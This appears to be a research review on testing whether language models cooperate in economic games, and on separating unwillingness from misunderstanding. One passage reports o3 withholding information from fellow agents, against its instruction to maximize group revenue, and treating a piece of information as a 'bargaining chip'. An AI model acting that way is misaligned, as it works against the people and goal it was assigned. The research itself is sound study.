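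Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of the three patterns. Its cooperation rate fell by almost half in the last round, so it evidently adjusted to the ending in some games but not others. An average over all ten rounds would not show this drop, since its overall rate of 69.0% was close to Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5%.

The models that always defected are as hard to interpret as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 Nano may have considered only the current round or expected every partner to defect.

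### Is the developer the main predictor?

Affonso reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning capability or generation. The supplementary table he cites gives averages for each developer but no figures for the other three variables, so it doesn't support the comparison.

His published cooperation rates allow a rough check. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but sorting the models into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average. Whether a model is one of the nine frontier models or the 16 mostly cheaper ones accounts for 36%, compared with 4% for a random division into two groups. The frontier models cooperated 55% of the time on average and the other 16 cooperated 30%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between frontier status and cooperation.

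Developer and frontier status also overlap, because four of the six Claude models are in the frontier group. Within that group, the developer seems to matter. Against the same scripted opponents, the frontier Claude models averaged 70%, compared with 46% for Google's and 42% for OpenAI's. Among the 16 cheaper models, the developer accounts for 26% of the variation, less than the 40% expected from random grouping. The evidence therefore better supports a difference between the frontier Claude models and their frontier rivals than a general rule about developers.

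Frontier status isn't a clean measure of capability either, because the frontier models faced only scripted strategies, while the cheaper models also played one another. The scripted opponents were more cooperative. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the round before 72% of its moves, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of this difference. If every model had kept those response rates but faced opponents that cooperated half the time, the frontier models would have averaged 39% cooperation and the cheaper ones 28%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 11, and the correlation with frontier status falls from 0.60 to about 0.41. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since a cooperative model makes reciprocating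 opponents more cooperative, or too little, since some cheaper models may have learned during a game that their opponents were unreliable.

The frontier results are also less precise. Each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent once, while the cheaper models were scheduled to play each one five times. The margin of error for a frontier model's overall rate is about 6 to 10 percentage points. This is small enough to distinguish GPT-5.3 from the Claude models, but the data support few conclusions about how a model treated any particular opponent.

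### Can capability benchmarks predict cooperation?

Affonso didn't correlate cooperation with any external capability benchmark, so he bases his conclusion that benchmarks can't predict it on the contrast with his own games of skill. Those games are a poor substitute for a capability index. Cheap and expensive models showed no detectable difference in their scores on these games, even though the price per game varied about 30-fold. General benchmarks easily separate such models, so his games probably missed real differences in ability.

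A narrow range of scores also weakens any correlation. If two variables correlate at 0.5 in a broad population, the expected correlation is about 0.28 in a sample with half the spread in one of them. Epoch AI describes the same effect among benchmarks, whose rankings tend to match when the models span many years and may differ when the models are all recent. The similar coordination scores therefore can't show that competence has no effect on cooperation.

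The opponents could hide an effect as well. Affonso used 13 scripted strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player does best against five of them (tit-for-tat, three close variants and grim trigger) by cooperating for the first nine of the ten rounds. Against five others (always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, and two strategies that do the opposite of the player's last move), it does best by defecting in every round. A selfish player who recognized each of these ten opponents would cooperate in 45% of rounds, and a player who tossed a coin would cooperate in 50%. These players would get nearly the same cooperation score despite being at opposite ends of the range of competence.

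Affonso is right that capability can't precisely predict an individual model's cooperation. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both frontier models and faced the same opponents, yet one cooperated 23.0% of the time and the other 71.5%. But capability can still distort correlations between games. If capability correlated with cooperation at 0.41 in each of two games, the same as the adjusted correlation between frontier status and cooperation, it would add about 0.17 to the correlation between cooperation in the two games.

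## How can a test separate unwillingness to cooperate from failure to understand?

A capability index measures how able a model is across many tasks, but not whether it understood the game it was playing. To find out, researchers can change the game's incentives while keeping its difficulty the same, or measure understanding directly.

### Pairing a dilemma with a harmony game

A researcher can present a harmony game, where cooperating always earns more, in the same words and format as a prisoner's dilemma. Both games then require the agent to compare four payoffs and find the more profitable action. A selfish agent that can do this will cooperate in the harmony game and defect in a one-shot dilemma.

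*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo, Feng and colleagues, used such a pair of games. The researchers described each game as a choice between two investment projects, green (cooperation) and blue (defection), so that the names would not suggest an answer. The table shows the agent's own points.

| Own choice | Dilemma, partner green | Dilemma, partner blue | Harmony, partner green | Harmony, partner blue |
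|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Blue | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated in every round.

Ill will is an unlikely reason for the older models' failures. In this harmony game, both players always earn the same number of points, so defecting can't put an agent ahead. Defecting would make sense only for an agent that cared more about reducing its partner's points than about keeping its own. The models' explanations point to misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, although blue earns 3 if the partner also chooses blue. GPT-4o kept defecting because both players had defected in the previous round.

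De Melo and colleagues also tested six open models, and none cooperated in every round, not even the two that reason before answering.

When the researchers reduced the newer models' reasoning to its lowest setting, they saw one defection. Claude's partner had chosen blue four times in a row, and Claude switched to blue to try to change its partner's behavior. Claude lost 4 points by switching, but it would have gained 1 extra point in every later round if its partner had switched to green. The choice was a gamble and not necessarily a misreading of the payoffs. A one-shot harmony game would be a cleaner control because there is no future behavior to influence.

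In the last of 20 rounds of the dilemma with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 games, Gemini 3 Flash in 55 and GPT-5.2 in none. All three could find the more profitable action in the harmony game, which has the same form, so a general inability to compare payoffs doesn't explain the difference. Claude may still have overlooked that no rounds follow the last one. The harmony game can't detect that mistake, because cooperation is the better choice in every round.

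A harmony game also fails to detect an agent that cooperates by default. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four open models on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers changed the payoffs, but all four models mixed the two actions when the labels were Circle and Square. A model that follows the word "cooperate" would get a perfect score in a harmony game even if it ignored the payoffs.

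Neutral names are therefore essential, and the two games should also use payoffs of similar size. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that payoff scale affected how much models cooperated, even though scale alone doesn't change which action earns more.

### Correcting for random choices

Researchers could also use a harmony game to adjust a dilemma score. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes a share *e* of its choices at random (its lapse rate). All of its deliberate choices in the harmony game are cooperative, and so is a share *a* of its deliberate choices in a one-shot dilemma. Then

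harmony cooperation = 1 − *e*/2

dilemma cooperation = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*/2.

One model cooperates 80% of the time in the harmony game and 44% in the dilemma. The first equation gives *e* = 0.4. The second then becomes 0.44 = 0.6*a* + 0.2, so *a* = 0.4. Another model cooperates 100% of the time in the harmony game and 40% in the dilemma, which gives *e* = 0 and again *a* = 0.4. The two models are equally willing to cooperate, and the difference between their dilemma scores comes entirely from random choices.

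This correction assumes the lapse rate is the same in both games. If the first model chose at random 80% of the time in the dilemma because that game was harder for it, its *a* would be 0.2 instead of 0.4. The lapse rates might well differ between the games under the payoffs that de Melo and colleagues used. An agent whose partner picks blue loses 4 points by choosing the less profitable action in the harmony game but only 1 in the dilemma, so the mistake is easier to notice in the harmony game.

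The correction also magnifies sampling error, especially for the models that lapse most often and so need the most correction. With 100 independent choices in each game, the margin of error for *a* is about 10 percentage points for the model that never lapses and 16 points for the model with a lapse rate of 0.4. For a model that cooperates 60% of the time in the harmony game, the margin is about 50 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

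Correcting two dilemma scores with the same harmony score creates another problem. If a model's harmony score happens to be too high, and the model cooperates less than half the time in both dilemmas, both corrected scores will also be too high. Across many models, this shared error would make the corrected scores correlate even if willingness in one dilemma were unrelated to willingness in the other. A researcher can avoid this by running a separate harmony game for each dilemma.

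The older models' mistakes were not random, which is a more basic difficulty. Their 60% cooperation in the harmony game implies a lapse rate of 0.8, which would mean that only 20% of their choices were deliberate. Their cooperation in the dilemma could then vary by at most 20 percentage points between kinds of partner. But average cooperation in the experiment with these models was about 40 points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones, who cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating.

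In the harmony game, too, the older models mostly cooperated with generous partners. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the models were matching their partners' behavior, a consistent rule applied in a game it doesn't suit. Only a fuller model of decision errors could correct for such mistakes.

### Contributions that help nobody

To detect an agent that cooperates by default, a researcher needs the opposite control, a game in which cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff and benefits nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a game about shared risk. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, all the players lose their remaining units with probability *p*. When *p* is zero, missing the target has no consequences, so every contribution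 is wasted, and neither kindness nor caution gives a player a reason to contribute.

The researchers ran the game with and without an opening statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows how many of their 40 units players contributed on average.

| Model | No stated goal, *p* = 0 | Own payoff only, *p* = 0 | Own payoff only, *p* = 0.1 | Own payoff only, *p* = 0.9 |
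|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models wasted much of their money when the prompt stated no goal. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped once they knew that only their own payoff counted, so they could evidently recognize a useless contribution. They had probably assumed that they were supposed to reach the target. So besides being unwilling to cooperate or misunderstanding the rules, an agent may understand the game but guess its goal wrongly. Grok kept contributing nearly everything, which is much harder to explain without some failure of understanding.

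Only the zero-risk game rules out caution as a reason for contributing. At *p* = 0.1, a player who contributes 20 units and helps the group reach the target keeps 20 for certain, while a player who contributes nothing keeps 36 on average if the group misses the target. Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed about 20, which could be an error or extreme caution about losing everything.

### Help that costs nothing

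*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, tested agents that neither gain nor lose by helping. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked for 20 rounds. Each agent started with 10 of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed which agents held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, and an agent kept any piece it sent.

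The prompt told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue, so an agent that followed it would always help. Helping requires no sacrifice, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason either to help or to refuse. This removes the usual selfish reason for refusing, but because agents give nothing up, the test doesn't measure a disposition to cooperate as defined earlier.

To set a benchmark, the researchers wrote a program that always requested, sent and submitted whatever it could. It completed 204 tasks on average, and the models' results are percentages of this ceiling.

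To find out where each model went wrong, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so they mainly had to reply. In another, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The researchers also tried two simple remedies without automation. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The other was a payment of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task.

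| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Payment for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 68.5% | 61.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 76.9% | 67.3% |
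| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash both performed poorly at baseline, so they would have looked similar on a single cooperation score, but they did poorly for opposite reasons. When replies were automated, o3 reached 94.9% of the ceiling, so it could clearly request information and submit tasks, but it reached only 15.2% when requests were automated and it mainly had to reply. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86.4% when it mainly had to reply and 25.6% when it had to make the requests.

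The conference's plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* distinguishes models that were unwilling to help from models that were unable to act competently. The evidence for unwillingness is strongest for o3. The researchers searched the private notes agents wrote each round and found language about withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini-2.5-Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". o3's output also nearly tripled when sending earned a payment.

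Even so, o3 may have misunderstood its situation. It gained nothing by holding back information, and the group would have earned more if everyone had shared freely. An agent that wanted to maximize group revenue but mistook the job for a market might have behaved the same way. Automation showed that o3's problem was failing to reply to others, but not why it failed.

### How far the automation results go

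Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit protocols help models that lack competence and that small payments help models that lack willingness. Their results for o3 fit this rule, since it gained far more from the payment than from the protocol, but their results for GPT-5-mini and o3-mini don't. The researchers classified both as lacking willingness because they did very well with automated replies and badly with automated requests, yet both gained more from the protocol than from the payment. The protocol also told agents to send information when asked, so it may have made them more willing as well as more competent.

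The results for o3-mini raise doubts about the automation itself. In the main results, it answered 94.6% of requests at baseline, which doesn't look like unwillingness. But when the system took over the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%, even though automating the right requests should have made the work easier.

When requests were automated, o3-mini still answered 76.5% of them, but it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95.4% at baseline. Submitting one's own finished task takes no willingness to help others, so automation probably changed the job as well as isolating willingness. The agents may have lost track of tasks for which they no longer gathered the information themselves, or the automatic messages may have distracted them.

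Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private notes contained clear language about withholding or bargaining, which is also evidence against deliberate refusal. The baseline figure is uncertain because another table in the paper lists o3-mini's response rate as 70.5% for what appears to be the same set of games.

The study's main claim, that capability doesn't predict cooperation, is based on the correlation between Chatbot Arena ratings and baseline output. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong positive or negative relationship.

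Baseline output also combines asking and replying, two skills that were almost unrelated across the eight models. Results with automated requests correlate with results with automated replies at −0.17. Capability could improve how well models ask but reduce how readily they reply, and these effects might cancel in the total. Correlating capability with each automated condition separately would be more informative, although eight models would still be too few.

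### Comprehension questions

Researchers can also ask an agent about the game. De Melo and colleagues quizzed every model on the rules and the setting before play began. All of the models answered every question correctly, including the three that later cooperated only 60% of the time in the harmony game. Correct answers didn't guarantee sensible play, as in experiments on people.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company can develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster and pays more immediately, but it increases the chance that the winner will lose everything. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question the researchers asked.

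| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Calculating the final score | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race from its history | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model would have appeared fully competent on a quiz about rules and single-round payoffs, although it could rarely do the calculations that a repeated game requires. A comprehension test should therefore include the hardest calculation that a good decision depends on.

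Even a correct calculation may not affect what a model does. Huynh and colleagues asked their five models 3,600 questions about the rules of the shared-risk game, and the models answered all of them correctly. The researchers also asked which earns more on average, contributing 2 units in every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. The first option leaves a player with 20 units and the second with an average of 40 × (1 − *p*), so the better option changes at *p* = 0.5.

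Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna answered this question correctly between 84% and 100% of the time. When the risk was 10%, they answered in the first and fifth rounds that contributing nothing earned more 97% of the time. The same players still contributed 20.1 units on average at that risk, almost as much as the 20.3 they contributed when the risk was 90%. The prompt in these games didn't tell players to maximize their own payoff, so they may have known the more profitable strategy and chosen another. A comprehension test can show that an agent was able to find the selfish choice, but not that it considered that choice when it acted.

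Questions can also influence the behavior they are supposed to explain. An agent that has just calculated which action earns more may be more likely to choose it. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by asking their questions in separate conversations that had no effect on the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) questioned the agents after each match.

A test can also give the agent the results of the calculation, but this isn't neutral either. Pham and colleagues gave their model a card listing the immediate consequences of each combination of moves. Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, while the average payoff hardly changed. The margins of error overlap, so the increase may be due to chance. If it is real, the card may have drawn the model's attention to the current round, where unsafe development always has the higher payoff, and away from the risk that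 builds up over the race.

### Telling an agent what its partner will do

An agent may understand every payoff and still defect because it expects its partner to defect. Scripted partners like those in Affonso's games remove part of this problem, but the models still have to work out each partner's strategy from its moves.

Huynh and colleagues didn't tell their models that some partners were scripted, which makes early contributions hard to interpret. If five partners never contribute, the group can't reach its target, but an agent needs a few rounds to find this out. The researchers therefore counted contributions made after the result was certain. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna wasted almost nothing. With partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B wasted 12.1 units and Grok 11.1. With partners who always contributed the maximum, Qwen wasted 8.1 units and Grok 16.2 after the group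 had reached its target. No belief about the partners could justify these contributions, but some may have come from mistakes in adding up the pool, because the prompt didn't display the total.

A test could tell the agent its partner's strategy in advance, as Duffy and colleagues did for people playing against robots, so that the agent wouldn't have to guess it. The agent would still have to plan a good response. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between two options but didn't act on the prediction. The researchers then had the model predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, which Pham and colleagues say can improve coordination.

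Disclosing that the partner is a program can also remove an agent's reason to be kind, because the agent may see no one who could benefit from its cooperation. A caring agent would then defect, and the test would misclassify it as selfish. De Melo and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the models that their scripted partners were participants from an online pool, but that works only if the models believe it.

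In a one-shot dilemma, a researcher could instead tell the agent that its partner has already cooperated. The agent then has no move to predict and no later rounds to plan for, so it only has to decide whether to give up some points for the partner's benefit. It might still cooperate to repay the partner rather than out of general concern for others.

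## Do simple allocation choices measure concern for others without measuring capability?

In an allocation task such as the dictator game, the agent splits money with a passive stranger who has done nothing for it and can do nothing in return, so repayment can't be a motive. Only the agent acts, so it doesn't have to predict another player's move, plan for later rounds or choose between equilibria. It only has to compare its own payoff with the recipient's, and a selfish agent should easily see that it earns most by keeping everything. Giving therefore can't be strategic cooperation, and it is less likely than contributing in a public goods game to come from confusion.

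The standard dictator game is a crude measure of concern for others, though, because each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar. An agent that valued the recipient's money at 80% of its own would keep everything. The same agent would cooperate with a cooperating partner in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating instead of defecting lowers its own payoff by 2 points and raises its partner's by 3. Measuring how much an agent cares about others therefore requires varying how much it gives up for each unit the recipient gains.

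### The social value orientation slider

Social value orientation is how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a test of it with six main items. In each item, the person picks an allocation from a range between two endpoints.

| Item | Less for the recipient (self, other) | More for the recipient (self, other) | Price of giving the recipient one more point |
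|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | Nothing |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | Nothing, and the chooser gains too |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 2.33 points |
| 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 0.41 points |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 point |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 points |

The score is an angle, calculated from the averages over the six items:

angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)).

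Suppose an agent's choices average 85 points for itself and 76 for the recipient. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 35 and 26, and arctan(26/35) is about 37 degrees. Murphy and colleagues divide these angles into four categories.

| Category | Angle | Score of a perfectly consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° if it always gives the recipient the most |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.48° if it always picks the most equal option |
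| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° if it always takes the most for itself |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° if it always maximizes its lead |

A consistent individualist can get any of a range of scores because every option in item 1 gives it 85 points, so it has no reason to prefer one over another.

An angle of about 37 degrees can come from different motives. An agent that gives the recipient's points any fixed weight between 0.43 and 1 helps in items 1, 2, 4 and 6 but not in items 3 and 5, which also produces an angle of 37 degrees. Nine optional items separate a preference for equality from a preference for the largest total. In one of them, an agent can choose an equal split of about 92 points each, or a larger total with 100 for itself and 90 for the recipient.

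People's scores are stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their first and second angles correlated at 0.915. In a separate group of 100, the angle had a correlation of only 0.24 with cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Signs of error or spite

Item 2 works like a harmony game, since the option with 100 and 50 is best for both people. An agent that chooses 85 and 15 leaves both with fewer points, so it has either made a mistake or wants the largest possible lead over the recipient (70 points rather than 50). A spiteful agent would also choose 85 and 15 every time in item 1, while an agent that misread the options would be less consistent.

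The six items also pair each of four allocations with every other, so the answers imply a ranking. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no coherent ranking. Murphy and colleagues found that 98% of their participants were consistent. However, one consistent set of answers is weak evidence. If we count only which end of each range an agent leans towards, 24 of the 64 possible patterns are consistent, so an agent that answered at random would pass 37.5% of the time, but would pass three times in a row only about 5% of the time.

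These checks matter because errors affect the score. Random answers average 80 points for the agent and 62.5 for the recipient, an angle of 22.6 degrees, just inside the prosocial category. Errors therefore make selfish agents look kinder and prosocial agents more selfish. With a lapse rate of 40%, a selfish agent's score would rise from about 8 degrees to 13, and a prosocial agent's would fall from 37 to 32. The task is much easier than a repeated game, but capability can still affect the score.

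### Equal splits

Language models usually give more than people do in the dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the same request. Most models typically split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they usually gave more than half. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that more often favored itself.

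An allocation task can't measure differences between models if nearly all of them give half. This happened in a pilot study in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), where every model chose the balanced option every time over the selfish and generous ones. When Andric removed the balanced option, the share of generous choices ranged from 48% to 85% across 24 models. However, his prompts asked the models to advise a friend, so the scores reflect what they recommend, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

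That difference can be large. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open models a dictator game from three perspectives. The model advised "Player A", who divides the money, was told to be Player A, or was addressed directly as "you". The table shows the estimated share given to the other player for seven of the models.

| Model | Advises Player A | Is told to be Player A | Is addressed as "you" |
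|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The advice helps show whether a model understands the game. Llama 4 Scout told Player A to give almost nothing, so it could evidently work out which choice earns the most. It gave nearly half when it played the game itself, and this can't be because it was unable to find the selfish choice. For Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which recommended an equal split as well, comparing advice with play can't distinguish fairness from misunderstanding.

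Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality. If a model gives away a share *p* of the money, its value for that split is

value = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The α term penalizes keeping more than half, and the β term penalizes giving away more than half. Below an equal split, each extra dollar given costs the model a dollar and reduces the α penalty by 2α dollars, so the best choice is to give half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of α are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 0.42 for people. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its α.

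They conclude that most of these models dislike inequality more than people do. The estimates support the direction of this difference but not its size, because the formula has a third unknown, λ, for how randomly the model chooses, and different combinations of α, β and λ predict the same offers. For Phi 4, the published values (α = 1.48, β = 1.82, λ = 0.31) fit no better than α = 0.81, β = 0.24 and λ = 0.10. Both values of α are above 0.5, which means only that Phi 4 usually prefers an equal split.

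### Recalling the approved answer

Dictator games are easy but well known, so models were probably trained on a lot of text about them, including the view that sharing is the decent thing to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people rated giving half as the most appropriate choice, whether the dictator was a person or a language model. A model could reproduce this answer without weighing the recipient's interests.

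The explanations Cook and colleagues collected suggest that some models rely on what they have read and sometimes recall the wrong game. In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the recipient rejects the offer. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the recipient could also reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot. Phi 4 nevertheless justified giving 40% by writing that offers of 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 gave nothing and wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both models were predicting the recipient's response, even though it couldn't reduce their earnings. A version with no option to reject would avoid this problem.

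Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade to reduce the influence of prior knowledge. A trader could sell a position at full value or offer an institutional buyer a discount, and neither Llama 4 model offered one. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise had made them rely less on the research literature. But giving a financial institution a discount isn't morally the same as sharing money with a person, so a caring agent might also refuse. A better disguise would keep a human recipient who benefits and change the familiar wording and numbers. It could also leave out the equal split, for example by having the agent choose between 90 points for itself and 20 for the recipient, or 80 and 60.

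Comparing a model's choices in the dictator and ultimatum games can show whether it understands the difference between them. A selfish agent should give nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, and offer something in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator and offered more in the ultimatum game, where it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being rejected. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also offered more in the ultimatum game.

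Five of the ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the opposite, offering less when the other player could refuse. An agent committed to equal splits might offer the same amount in both games, but neither fairness nor self-interest is an obvious reason to offer less. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the games. If so, some models' generosity as dictators may depend more on the wording than on the payoffs.

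### Sensitivity to wording

Wording mattered in other experiments too. Einwiller and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". Replacing a short general instruction with the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several models more generous. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more after the researchers induced sadness. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma found no clear pattern across models in the effects of prompt wording.

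These results show that a score from one prompt can't establish a stable disposition, but they don't make the scores meaningless, since people's generosity also varies with the situation. Einwiller and colleagues also found models that barely changed, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, which stayed close to an equal split throughout. That stability could reflect either a firm preference for fairness or a memorized answer.

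A model may also lose nothing it values by giving. The money is imaginary, and Einwiller and colleagues list a lack of self-interest among the possible explanations for equal splits. If a model has no use for the money, giving it away doesn't show that the model would accept a real loss to benefit someone else. Other economic games have this problem too, but it is especially serious for a test meant to measure sacrifice.

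### Generosity inside one model

The evidence so far concerns what models choose. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produces its choices. The model gave away 46.4% of the money by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and selected 2,048 features that consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They then checked which of these were relatively more active on benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and which on quicker judgments, such as whether a sentence sounds positive.

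To test whether the features affected giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this to the reasoning-related features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the features for quicker judgments and 0.6 for a random group of the remaining features.

So even a simple allocation seems to draw on some of the same internal features as reasoning. Those features can carry selfish or fair considerations, so the overlap doesn't mean that better reasoning causes more giving. The researchers combined the differences between the generous and selfish prompts into a single adjustment to the model's activity. Adding it raised the share of money that the model sent in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8%. Contributions in a public goods game moved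 in the same directions, while answers to three short reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

This is some of the most direct evidence that generosity can vary separately from ability and affect behavior in several games at once. But it comes from one small model, and three puzzles are too few to rule out a change in general capability. It is also unclear what the adjustment represents. In the ultimatum game, the more "generous" version of the model required a larger minimum share to accept an offer. Greater concern for the other player would not explain this, but a stronger preference for equal splits would.

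### The slider as a test for language models

The slider offers more varied choices than a dictator game, and its scores can separate agents that would all give half of $10. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gave the slider to eight models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when asked for its own choice, but as prosocial when asked to predict what a human participant would choose.

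Reversing the order of the nine options for each item also lowered scores on average. A tendency to favor options near the top of the list could explain this. A model that always chose the first option would score about 30 degrees with the order printed in the researchers' prompts, which counts as prosocial, and about 15 degrees with the order reversed, which counts as individualistic. The consistency check would flag such a model, because its implied ranking would be inconsistent in both cases. GPT-5.4's score rose when the order was reversed, so this tendency can't explain every model's results.

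Saponara and colleagues then used the slider to assign an orientation instead of measuring one. They showed each model the six choices of a real participant and told it to act accordingly in a centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take 75% of a growing pot and end the game. Models given more prosocial profiles generally passed more often, as people with such profiles do. The profiles reduced the average gap between the models' behavior and people's by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another.

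This shows that the models could work out how a person with a given orientation would behave. That takes ability, and older models were worse at it. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), three models chose the right split when told to value equality or self-interest, but did poorly when told to be altruistic or to maximize the joint total. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used the slider to grade how well models acted out an assigned orientation. A slider score can therefore measure role-playing skill if the prompt suggests a role, and a capable model may infer a role that the researcher didn't intend.

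### Correlations with capability

No published study seems to have taken the obvious next step of giving the slider to many models and correlating their angles with a capability index. Some evidence suggests that capability affects at least the consistency of allocation choices. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that smaller open models made more scattered decisions across several economic tasks.

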